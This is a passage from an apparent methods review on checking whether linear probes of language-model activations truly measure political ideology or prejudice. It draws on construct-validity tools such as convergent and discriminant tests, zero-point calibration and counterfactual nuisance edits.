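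This is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The outlets have no voting record or DW-NOMINATE score, and their ratings come from people reading articles. A probe that had only memorised senators' scores would have no basis for scoring the *Wall Street Journal*. The test also makes it unlikely that the direction encodes literal party membership, since outlets don't belong to parties.

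Outlets do have reputations for taking sides, however, so a direction that tracks party association would place Fox News and Mitch McConnell together. Even a score that only sorted outlets correctly into three equal groups (left, centre and right), with random order within each group, would have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the published ratings, well above any the probes achieved. The model may also have seen those ratings during training.

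Cases in which party and ideology diverge would be a better test. A conservative magazine that campaigned against Donald Trump should score high on an ideology probe and lower on a probe for Republican sympathy. Kim and colleagues have the predictions for individual outlets but don't analyse such cases.

Kim and colleagues also applied the probes word by word to essays on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Passages that present the case for immigration score as liberal, and passages about its problems score as conservative. These examples are the closest the paper comes to measuring the politics of a text instead of a named speaker. The paper presents them as illustrations and leaves systematic evaluation to later work.

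### Where zero lies

A rank correlation does not depend on where a scale's zero point lies. But the claim that a text is "right-leaning" because it scores above zero is true only if zero means the same for that text as for the texts used to train the probe. Two papers by the political scientist Wendy Tam provide an unusually clear case in which the meaning of zero differs.

For *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by the member's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935. If a member's tweets appeared in both the training and the test data, some of that performance could come from recognising individual members and their favourite subjects.

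The model's activations contain more information about the party of a tweet's author than its answers show. When Tam asked the model which party each tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. The two parties' average probe scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart, and if each party's scores are normally distributed, the best cutoff would classify about 83% of tweets correctly.

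A difference-of-means direction from the same tweets reached an AUROC of only 0.715. The gap can arise even if partisanship occupies a single dimension, although *The Amplifying Mirror* interprets it as a sign of several. Suppose that being Republican adds (1, 0) to a tweet's activations and that the topic adds (t, t), where t varies widely but equally in both parties. The difference of means is (1, 0), so a Republican tweet scores 1 + t, a Democratic tweet scores t, and the scores vary much more with topic than with party. A trained probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which cancel t and leave only the party difference.

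*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) then applied the trained probe to 84 prompts. Most were unfinished sentences on contested issues, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others concerned history, science or how to cook a steak. The model answered all of them neutrally, usually by listing several points of view. But the probe's scores, which Tam computed from the prompts' activations, were almost all positive.

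| Texts scored with the same probe | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts, which the model answered neutrally | 0.169 | 0.07 |

Taken literally, the probe's scores would make the average prompt more Republican than roughly four out of five Republican tweets. Tam rejects this reading because the answers don't lean right. She attributes the scores partly to the probe's training tweets and partly to a formal, list-like style that happened to be more common among Republicans.

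A probe's score can be thought of as the sum of a text's political leaning and a constant for its type of text. The constant cancels when two tweets are compared, so the probe can rank tweets well, but a comparison between a tweet and a prompt also includes the difference between their constants. The constants could differ for many reasons, since a tweet here is a finished message by a politician and a prompt is half a sentence awaiting a reply.

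Tam attributes 0.114 of the 0.169 offset to a constant that reflects where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. This is hard to accept as it stands, because 0.114 is outside the possible range for that average. Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets average 0.080, so the average of all tweets must lie between those values. The offset is real, but its source is only partly known. The constant may represent something else, or the two calculations may have processed the activations differently.

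Researchers can correct for this by finding the zero point again for each new kind of text. They could write left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same 84 prompts and score them all. If the left-leaning versions averaged 0.12 and the right-leaning ones 0.22, the zero point for prompts would be 0.17. If both averaged 0.17, the probe would not be able to tell left from right in prompts, even if it sorted tweets well.

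Kim and colleagues' results may have the same problem. When they asked their three models for essays without assigning a political role, the average word scored 0.054 for Llama-2, 0.048 for Vicuna and 0.143 for Mistral, all on the conservative side of zero. They suggest that Mistral may have a conservative skew. Yet GPT-4o, whose ratings agreed closely with those of a politically balanced panel, rated the models' ordinary statements on the same issues as somewhat liberal. The essays and statements came from different prompts, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But because the probe's scale was learned from politicians' names, there is little reason to trust the sign of a small average over the words of an essay.

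Moving a probe between models is riskier still. Tam also scored the 84 prompts with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model before its developers trained it to follow instructions and meet behavioural standards. The scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, more than four times the range in the Instruct model. Tam cautions that base-model scores "should not be interpreted as carrying partisan valence", because the later training changes which features are active, and says that a probe trained on the base model would be needed. The scores still resemble a political scale, with the highest for a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the lowest for one about the American Civil Liberties Union.

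Her caution weakens one of her main conclusions, that this later training compresses the partisan signal. If the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, their wider spread may not reflect partisan differences either. Researchers could settle this by training a second probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets, then comparing the two models' spreads, each as a fraction of the gap between that model's scores for Democratic and Republican tweets.

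### Beyond the two American parties

Ideology and party are less closely linked in a parliament with many parties than in Congress, so a probe that works there might seem less likely to be detecting party instead of ideology. Nourji tried such a probe on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. His criterion comes from the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied NOMINATE to European roll calls. The first dimension of their scores runs from left to right, and the second from support for European integration to opposition.

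The best heads reached 0.667 in Llama-3.1, 0.458 in Qwen and 0.415 in Llama-2, far below the American results. The age of the data doesn't explain the gap, because probes for the US Congresses of 1999 to 2005 reached 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that the models were trained on less text about European legislators, that much of the relevant text is not in English, and that the European left–right dimension may differ from the American one. His experiments can't separate these explanations. Correlations were also 0.08 to 0.17 lower for legislators the probes hadn't seen than for the training half, compared with a drop of 0.01 to 0.02 for the 116th Congress.

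Despite the lower scores, the same heads tended to do well in both settings. When Nourji ranked every head by its performance, the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from the backwards-spelling task correlated with either one at only 0.48 to 0.62. The model therefore seems to use the same heads for some of its information about politicians on both continents. But the same pattern would appear if those heads carried facts about political affiliation in general rather than ideology.

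A test within parties is still needed when there are more of them. If five parties of equal size did not overlap in ideology, a score based only on party would reach a rank correlation of √(1 − 5 × 0.2³), or 0.98. The groups in the European Parliament do overlap, so party alone would achieve less, and how much less depends on the real data. Part of the probe's 0.667 could also come from information about whether a name is Italian or Swedish, if the delegations from those countries leaned in different directions.

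In an appendix, Kim and colleagues applied their Llama-2 probes, trained on American data, to 411 political parties outside the United States. They compared the predictions with the left–right positions that the Manifesto Project derives from parties' election programmes. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was highest in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), and negative in some other countries. Each national figure is imprecise because a single country has few parties. Many parties also have names that indicate their politics, so a prompt that mentions a "Labour" or "Conservative" party already reveals much of the answer. Still, the pattern is consistent with an axis learned largely from English-language politics, and a probe labeled "ideology" would mislead users who applied it to countries where the correlation is negative.

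Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, examined how language affects the criterion measure itself. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction in each. Larger models generally scored further towards the libertarian left, but scores also varied by language. In Aya-Expanse-32B, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs, and economic scores in 44. In the 8-billion-parameter version, Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian right.

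They also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell liberal texts from conservative ones, with 1,280 English examples of each, and the probe on the best attention head was 90% accurate. They used these probes to choose where to steer the model, and the steering shifted its answers in several languages. They did not check whether the probes could sort Turkish or Slovenian texts correctly. Such a check would need texts labeled by people who know each country's politics, because a translated American text about gun control may have no clear place on the Slovenian political spectrum.

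### More than one dimension

Political views don't always fit on a single left-right axis, which is why DW-NOMINATE has a second dimension, studies of European politics use an axis for integration, and the Political Compass has two axes. A probe fitted to a single axis has to compress these differences into one dimension.

Hu and colleagues compared their four separate probes with a single left–right probe. The single probe did about as well on new statements from the same source as the training data, but it was less accurate on statements from elsewhere, where the separate probes stayed accurate. This supports splitting the concept. However, the outside statements came partly from the Eight Values questionnaire, which Hu and colleagues had also used to define their four dimensions. The test therefore shares some of its content with the training data, and an independent questionnaire would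 have been a stricter test.

The results also depend on the layer. One method finds the main direction of variation among the differences between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the directions it found for economic equality and state authority had a correlation of 0.85, although the framework places one on the left and the other on the right. Measuring "economic equality" at that layer would therefore have given high scores to calls for stronger policing. At layer 28, the correlation between the two directions was −0.17.

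Expert judgment can supply a criterion with more than one axis, as in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, where political scientists rate European parties on several scales. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary votes to learn a mapping from each party's votes to its position in a two-dimensional version of these ratings. It then asked language models to vote on the same motions and used the mapping to place them in the same space. The paper treats the models' positions as directly comparable with the parties' positions because the mapping stays the same. Tam's prompts give reason to doubt this, since her probe also stayed the same. Identical votes may indicate different views, because parties in government vote for motions they dislike to keep a coalition together, and a model has no coalition.

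Another solution is to replace the left-right axis with a separate probe for each party, as *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) does. Each probe is trained to predict whether a statement is attributed to that party. Such a score can be named without claiming more than its labels contain, and it can represent a party that is left-wing on pensions and right-wing on immigration. But it can't be used to determine whether one party is to the left of another.

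If a probe is said to measure a model's own political leanings, a researcher can compare its scores with the model's votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* asked 42 models to act as members of the House and vote on 1,221 real measures, and placed them on a two-dimensional map among 1,327 legislators. No one appears to have checked whether a probe's scores for a set of models agree with their positions on such a map. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared eight models with Swiss parties, once on a questionnaire that parliamentarians also answer and once on the questions put to voters in national referendums. It found that a model's political placement depends on which set of questions is used, so a probe could agree with a model's stated opinions but not with its votes, or the reverse.

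## When established measures disagree: prejudice

Members of Congress vote in public hundreds of times, which gives researchers a widely accepted criterion for at least one meaning of ideology. No comparable record exists for prejudice. People often hide it, and a single act, such as rejecting a job applicant, usually has innocent explanations as well. A researcher who wants to check a "prejudice" probe can choose among several established measures, but these agree only weakly, so a probe that matches one very closely can't match the others as closely.

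### Questionnaires and reaction times

The simplest way to measure prejudice is to ask people about it. A typical question has them rate their preference between White and Black people on a scale from 1 to 7, but some will give the answer that makes them look good. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, note that 62% of White respondents report liking both groups equally, despite large racial disparities in US schools, health care and courts. They suggest that social pressure can explain the contrast. The disparities also have other causes, so we can't infer from them how many of the 62% are hiding a preference.

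Psychologists introduced the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT) in 1998 to avoid relying on what people say about themselves. In the race version, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant words, and another round reverses the pairing. People who are faster with the first pairing get a score that indicates a preference for White people. In *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations*, participants took an average of 867 milliseconds to respond with the first pairing and 947 with the second.

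In the same study, the race IAT correlated at 0.25 with a questionnaire on symbolic racism and at 0.22 with one on blatant prejudice, while the two questionnaires correlated at 0.71 with each other. The race IAT also correlated at 0.53 with a second IAT, about oppression and privilege. Measures that shared a method agreed more than measures that supposedly shared a trait but not a method, as in the data on children's courtesy and honesty that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed.

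The IAT also predicts behaviour weakly, and the estimates have fallen as the evidence has grown. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found that the IAT had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions, compared with 0.361 for self-reports. It included topics unrelated to prejudice, such as consumer preferences. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity and found an average of about 0.14, judging by a statistical power calculation in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018).

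Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues analysed 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found that scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) had an average correlation of 0.10 with behaviour towards social groups, or 1% of the variance. Results varied so much that they expected correlations anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The average was 0.37 in 13 studies that met five criteria, such as measuring how people treat two groups instead of one. They combined these criteria after finding that each predicted stronger correlations in the same data, so 0.37 may be too high. After they corrected for measurement error, the IAT and self-reports each predicted some behaviour that the other did not, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 respectively.

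Reaction-time tests also differ in how well they predict outcomes. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, compared how well four such tests predicted 250 self-reported outcomes in more than 100,000 people. The best predictor was a variant of the IAT that tests associations with the stigmatised group alone.

### Two constructs or one poor measure

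Psychologists disagree about why IAT scores correlate so weakly with self-reports. One explanation is that people have automatic attitudes distinct from the ones they report. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* used Campbell and Fiske's design to measure 287 people's attitudes towards up to seven topics. A statistical model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes towards each topic fitted the data better than one with a single attitude per topic.

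The other explanation is that both methods measure the same attitude and the IAT measures it badly. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, estimates that about 20% of the variance in race IAT scores is valid. If 31% of the variance in questionnaire scores were valid, the two measures would correlate at √(0.20 × 0.31), or 0.25, even if they measured the same attitude. Schimmack also points to data on political orientation in which implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at 0.9 after correction for measurement error. The independent contribution of 0.14 that Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found amounts to about 2% of the variance in behaviour, and Schimmack notes that this assumes a perfectly reliable IAT.

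A correlation of 0.25 fits both explanations, so more correlations between one IAT and one questionnaire can't settle the dispute. A better test uses several measures of each kind. If automatic attitudes are distinct, different implicit measures should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-reports, even after accounting for their shared reliance on reaction times. Schimmack finds no such pattern in the data he examined. *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* replies that other theoretically justified models of the same data lead to different conclusions.

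In a meta-analysis of experiments, Forscher and Lai (2019) found that interventions could change people's scores on implicit measures, but that these changes did not explain any changes in behaviour.

### Associations and stereotypes in language models

Researchers then built versions of these tests for language models. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), which replaces reaction times with cosines between word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words. Each target word w gets the score

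s(w) = average cosine with list A − average cosine with list B

List A might contain men's names and list B women's names. The effect size is the difference in average score between two lists of target words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for all the words in both lists. If career words average 0.2, family words average −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.2, the effect size is 1.5.

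A large effect means that career words lie closer to men's names than family words do. This can happen because many writers assume that men have careers, or because many writers criticize that assumption. The score also partly reflects how well a model has learned its training data. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, better-performing models more strongly associated flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness. Better models also associated men more with pleasantness, contrary to the expected stereotype, so performance correlated negatively with the score for gender and pleasantness (−0.273 on text alone and −0.506 in one setting with images).

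Some evidence supports calling these associations "implicit". Morehouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which WEAT scores were related to people's implicit attitudes but not their explicit ones. They find this surprising, since people choose their words consciously. But they doubt that the distinction applies to a language model, which learns from the text of many people and may have no more control over one kind of answer than another.

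The stereotyping benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test which sentences a model assigns higher probability. One StereoSet item completes "Girls tend to be more … than boys" with the stereotype "soft", the alternative "determined" or the meaningless "fish". CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences. On both benchmarks, a model has no overall preference if it gives the stereotype a higher probability than its alternative half the time.

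Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited these two benchmarks and two others in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. They found that the benchmarks often didn't state clearly what they measured, and that many items rested on ambiguous or unstated assumptions. Suppose a pair contrasts "My grandmother can't use a computer" with "My nephew can't use a phone". A model's preference for the first sentence could be due to age, gender or the device. A probe that uses such pairs as a ready-made contrast set will learn a direction that mixes these differences.

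### Internal scores and biased behaviour

If internal scores measure a bias that affects decisions, models with higher scores should also make more biased decisions. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared internal scores with bias in decisions across hundreds of trained models and experimental settings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that they found no correlation that held reliably across settings. This result is about older systems. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early studies mostly used fixed word embeddings and tasks such as detecting toxic language or identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

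The evidence on later models is mixed. According to the same review, one 2023 study found weak or negligible correlations in models trained further for a specific task, while other studies found stronger ones in models that researchers only prompted. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that earlier work may have missed a real relationship by using different metrics for internal and behavioural bias. Applying the same metrics to both, it finds that biases in a pre-trained model can carry over to its later tasks. Using the same metrics removes one source of false disagreement, but it also makes agreement less convincing, because the two measures share a method. In August 2026, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* again reported a negative result, this time for associations between groups and status.

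Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, use a method closer to the probes discussed here. They computed a difference-of-means direction for a user's expertise from expert statements and novice ones such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then added a short description of the user, such as "I'm a woman", to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations and measured how far the activations lay along that direction. As a behavioural measure, they calculated the reading level of the models' answers from features such as sentence length and the share of difficult words. They tested three small open models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

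The expertise score varied more across demographic groups than the reading level did. Of income, race and gender, only income visibly changed the reading level in all three models. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside a model. Steering with the direction also changed the models' hiring decisions.

The evidence that the models are prejudiced is weaker. Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, which does not match the usual stereotype. The paper's text also describes differences by race and gender, but the caption of its main figure reports no significant differences for either. Some difference is expected anyway, because the words "man" and "woman" produce different activations, which will rarely score identically on any direction. Measuring the same differences on directions for unrelated concepts would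 show how large a difference has to be to count as unusual. Reading level is also a crude outcome measure, because a model can give a woman a patronising answer at the same reading level as its answer to a man.

### Matching the measure to its target

Morehouse and colleagues argue that we should not expect many of these measures to agree. Their framework, EcoLevels, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, classifies what they call "bias probes". Most of these are behavioural tests, in which researchers prompt a model and score its output, rather than classifiers trained on activations.

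The framework has three levels. In *association* tests, a model links words, for example by pairing "Jane" and "Jack" with "nurse" and "surgeon". *Task-dependent decisions* have a defined outcome, such as which of two students needs tutoring. *Naturalistic output* tests imitate real use, such as writing a cover letter. Morehouse and colleagues reviewed 24 tests of gender bias, of which 12 are association tests and seven are naturalistic output tests.

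Association tests tend to find strong links between gender and occupation, while tests with realistic résumés have found little or no difference between male and female applicants. Morehouse and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence about when the bias appears. For example, developers may have trained their models to be careful about hiring without changing the underlying associations. They predict that tests will correlate more strongly within a level than between levels, and that association tests will best match the real share of women in each occupation. If the second prediction is right, a high association score partly reflects accurate knowledge about the workforce.

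The framework chooses among tests using the *correspondence principle* from research on attitudes. A measure predicts best when it is as general or specific as its target. General feelings about Black people should predict overall behaviour towards them, while attitudes to Afro-textured hair should better predict a judgment about a hairstyle.

Morehouse and colleagues cite a study of this case, but its full results don't support the principle. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, asked White Americans about a Black woman whose employer required her to change her hairstyle to keep a job offer. When they pooled their studies, an IAT about hair predicted the answers no better than the general race IAT (the coefficients differed by −0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.05). The 2018 meta-analysis is consistent with this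 result. When coders rated correspondence without knowing the studies' results, their ratings predicted how well self-reports matched behaviour but had no significant effect for the IAT. The principle is therefore well supported for questionnaires but doubtful for indirect measures, which include probes on activations.

A simple calculation shows when specificity should matter for a probe. Suppose that prejudice has k equally variable facets, such as prejudice against women or older workers, and that any two facets correlate at c. A general score that averages all of them correlates with any one facet at

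r = √[(1 + (k − 1)c)/k]

With four unrelated facets, r is 0.5, so if a decision depends on one facet, a general probe would predict it only half as well as a perfect probe for that facet. If the facets correlate at 0.8, r is 0.92 and the specific probe would predict only slightly better than the general one. The formula also applies in the other direction, so a probe for one facet poorly predicts average bias over many kinds of decision.

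EcoLevels leaves out internal measures, partly because Morehouse and colleagues knew of no strong evidence that a model transmits bias reliably across its layers. Extending the principle to activations is therefore an inference. It suggests that a researcher who wants to predict how a model rates older engineers should train the probe on texts about older workers' competence and record activations while the model reads résumés.

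The comparison should also be made across texts within one model, because that is how a probe is used. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues correlated scores across models. A matching test would give the model two versions of each résumé that differ only in the applicant's age, and check whether résumés with a larger gap in the probe's scores also have a larger gap in the ratings. Fuentes and Mueller used 111 résumés in their hiring task, which would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26. An equal chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the average for the IAT, would require nearly 800 résumés.

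### Four things a "prejudice" direction may track

A direction computed from hateful posts may respond to the mention of a group, to a stereotype, to endorsement of the stereotype, or to hostile language. Most hateful posts contain all four, so researchers need sentences that contain only some of them to determine which ones the direction responds to.

| What the direction may track | Example sentence | Comparison sentence |
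|---|---|---|
| Mention of a group | "Two of the applicants are over sixty." | "Two of the applicants are from Leeds." |
| Knowledge of a stereotype | "Many people wrongly assume that older workers can't learn new software." | "Many people wrongly assume that older workers can't claim tax refunds." |
| Endorsement of a stereotype | "Many people rightly assume that older workers can't learn new software." | The same sentence with "wrongly" |
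| Hostile tone | "This useless printer has jammed again, and I hate it." | "This printer has jammed again." |

If prejudice means endorsing a negative stereotype, only the third comparison should change the score much. A higher score for the applicants over sixty would show that the score can change in response to a group's name alone, a fault toxicity detectors also have. Each comparison needs many sentences about many groups, because any single pair of sentences also differs in incidental ways.

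If prejudice means antipathy, the researcher has to test for hostility aimed at a group. "I can't stand older workers" expresses such hostility, whereas "My older colleague hates this useless printer" mentions a group and expresses hostility but isn't prejudiced. A score that adds one point for a group and one for hostility gives both sentences two points. A linear probe can separate them only if the model's activations already represent what the hostility is aimed at.

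The choice of negative examples determines how much of each ingredient enters the direction. Suppose every positive example contains all four ingredients. If the negatives are posts about the weather, all four have a weight of 1 in the additive model used earlier for manipulation. If the negatives are instead split equally among neutral mentions of the group, criticisms of a stereotype about it, and rants about objects, the weight of mentioning the group falls to 1/3 and the weights of the stereotype and of hostility fall to 2/3, while endorsement stays at 1. Adding politely worded prejudice to the positives would reduce the weight of hostility further.

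Knowledge and endorsement are especially easy to confuse, yet they can have opposite relationships with behaviour. In the last and largest study by Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji, participants who themselves judged Afro-textured hair unfavourably were more likely to side with the employer (coefficient 0.37), while those who believed that society judged it unfavourably were less likely to do so (−0.24). A measure that added the two beliefs together would predict the judgment much less well. A language model also needs to know a stereotype to recognise discrimination based on it, so a low score for knowledge is not necessarily desirable.

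### Invalid label or divided construct

Suppose a "prejudice" score correlates at only 0.2 with the gap in a model's ratings of older and younger applicants. A critic could say the label is invalid, and a defender could say prejudice has several parts and the two measures capture different ones. Before accepting either explanation, we need to rule out measurement error. If each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation corrected for error is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so much of the apparent disagreement is noise.

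The defender's reading needs a strict test because it can be used to defend almost any measure. Whenever two scores disagree, a defender can say that they measure two kinds of prejudice. Schimmack makes a similar complaint about researchers who now describe the IAT as a measure of associations between concepts. He compares this to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true, but people use thermometers to learn the temperature.

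A part of prejudice should have its own name if different methods of measuring it agree and it predicts something that the other parts do not. If stereotype knowledge is such a part, a probe and a word-pairing test for it should agree more with each other than either does with a measure of endorsement. Both should predict how well the model recognises discriminatory texts, while the endorsement measure should predict whether the model asserts the stereotype in its own advice.

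By this standard, there is little human evidence for a separate implicit prejudice, because the IAT adds little predictive power beyond self-reports. The case for dividing the construct is stronger in language models, where it doesn't depend on hidden attitudes. The tests are designed to differ in content, and a WEAT score can't show whether a model believes a stereotype or was only trained on text that mentions it. But dividing the construct doesn't explain every disagreement. If two association tests of the same stereotype in the same model still disagree after correction for error, at least one of them is mislabelled. A direction that responds to a stereotype whether the text describes people as "rightly" or "wrongly" believing it should have a name like "stereotype about older workers" rather than "prejudice", even if it perfectly separates hateful posts from harmless ones.

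## Separating the concept from its correlates

A score that perfectly separates hateful posts from harmless ones can still depend on something other than prejudice. Klein showed this algebraically with the score T + αN, where T is the target property and N is a nuisance (each 0 or 1). For any α between 0 and 1, the score separates T with an AUROC of 1, yet it changes when only N changes.

When T and N are correlated, even a score that gives the nuisance N more weight than the target T can have a high AUROC. Suppose N is 1 in 90% of the texts with the property and in 10% of the others. The score T + 1.5N ranks a pair wrongly only when the text with the property lacks N and the other text has it. That is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. N alone has an AUROC of 0.90.

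In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes on an image classifier to rely on correlates. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected the horseless images that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained another probe with these errors as its positive examples. The training data for these second probes contained no examples of the target, but they recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The positive examples came from the ordinary probe's own errors, which may account for some of this success. Still, a lead of seven points is weak evidence that an ordinary probe has learned "horse" rather than the things that tend to appear near horses.

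### Measuring a second trait

Campbell and Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to detect scores that follow the wrong trait or depend too much on the method. Suppose a researcher uses both a probe and human coders to score speeches for ideology (how conservative they are) and sentiment (how positive they sound). The correlations in this table are invented, and the numbers in parentheses are the reliabilities of the four scores.

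| | Ideology, probe | Sentiment, probe | Ideology, coders | Sentiment, coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sentiment, probe | 0.55 | (0.88) | | |
| Ideology, coders | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Sentiment, coders | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The entries 0.60 and 0.65, where two methods measure the same trait, are the convergent evidence. They have to be well above zero. They also have to exceed 0.20 and 0.25, where both the trait and the method differ. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this second requirement, though they admit it sounds too obvious to mention. The convergent entries should also exceed 0.55 and 0.30, where one method measures different traits. The ideology probe barely passes, with 0.60 against 0.55. If the two probes correlated at 0.70, the ideology probe would correlate more strongly with the sentiment probe than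 with human coding of ideology. A further requirement is that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, which can be tested only with at least three traits.

The classic example of failing to separate a concept from its correlates is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Campbell and Fiske treated its memory, comprehension and vocabulary tasks as three methods, each measuring both social intelligence and mental alertness. The social intelligence tasks correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and with mental alertness tasks of a different type at 0.29 to 0.40. The data therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait.

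Measurement error can distort these comparisons. Suppose the coders' ideology ratings had a reliability of only 0.50 and correlated with the ideology probe at 0.50. The probe would fail because 0.50 is lower than the 0.55, but correcting for error raises the 0.50 to 0.75 and the 0.55 to only 0.62, so the probe would pass. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, solve this by using several indicators for each combination of trait and method, estimating the error-free correlations, and testing whether they differ statistically. For a probe, contrast sets written by different authors could serve as the indicators.

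Even a perfect ideology probe would correlate with sentiment in the invented speeches, because coders find the conservative ones slightly more positive, so the correlation alone doesn't show a fault in the probe. The test of discriminant validity is whether the probe still correlates with sentiment when ideology is held fixed. Among speeches that coders consider equally conservative, the ideology probe has a partial correlation of only 0.09 with the coders' sentiment ratings, but 0.55 with the sentiment probe. The two probes therefore seem to share something other than sentiment as people perceive it, such as a response to speech length.

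Human coders can share a bias with the probe, and their agreement with it would then make the probe's score look more valid than it is. Li and colleagues give the example of toxicity classifiers that agree with human labelers partly because both treat African American English as toxic.

### Equally accurate probes with different mixtures

Klein tested directly whether accurate probes respond to a nuisance variable when the target stays fixed. He used two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and four main pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair and model, he fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer and fitting method, on samples of 2,000 texts. He varied how often the nuisance agreed with the target from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. The 90% condition is realistic for the occupation data, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are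 women.

He then used edits that change only the nuisance. For the biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped first names, pronouns and gendered nouns. For product reviews, it added or removed a negation (changing "doesn't work" to "fails", for example) or a reference to the writer. For restaurant reviews, he used versions that people had rewritten to change the opinion of the food but not of the service.

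Two language models judged each pair of texts without being told which was the original or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models rated the target as unchanged, the language as no less fluent, and the meaning as otherwise free of major changes. Both also had to rate the nuisance as changed, except in the product reviews, where he used a word list to check this. As a further check, he made *placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should leave the score almost the same.

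His main measure is the *counterfactual nuisance sensitivity*:

CF_N = average change in score when only N changes / average gap in score between the two target classes

The change counts as positive if the score moves in the direction the training correlation would predict. Klein measures the gap on texts in which T and N are unrelated, so the nuisance does not inflate it. A CF_N of 0.42 for gender means swapping the gender in a biography moves its occupation score by 42% of the gap between the average nurse's score and the average surgeon's.

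The *conflict test*, which doesn't require editing any texts, measures the AUROC for the target only on texts that reverse the correlation, here those about female surgeons and male nurses. Klein also measures *leakage*, which is how far the score's AUROC for predicting N is from 0.5 among texts with the same T. Applying all these measures to simple scores, with a 90% correlation between T and N, shows why several are useful.

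| Score | AUROC for T | Conflict test | Leakage | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T + 0.1N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T + 1.5N | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Leakage shows whether a score depends on the nuisance N, but not how much. The conflict test detects that dependence only when N outweighs the target. Real scores are noisy, so both results change more gradually. Klein calls the conflict test a stress test, not a measure of validity, because the score −N passes it perfectly without using the target.

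The next table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01, after training with a 90% correlation.

| Target | Nuisance | CF_N in Qwen | CF_N in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
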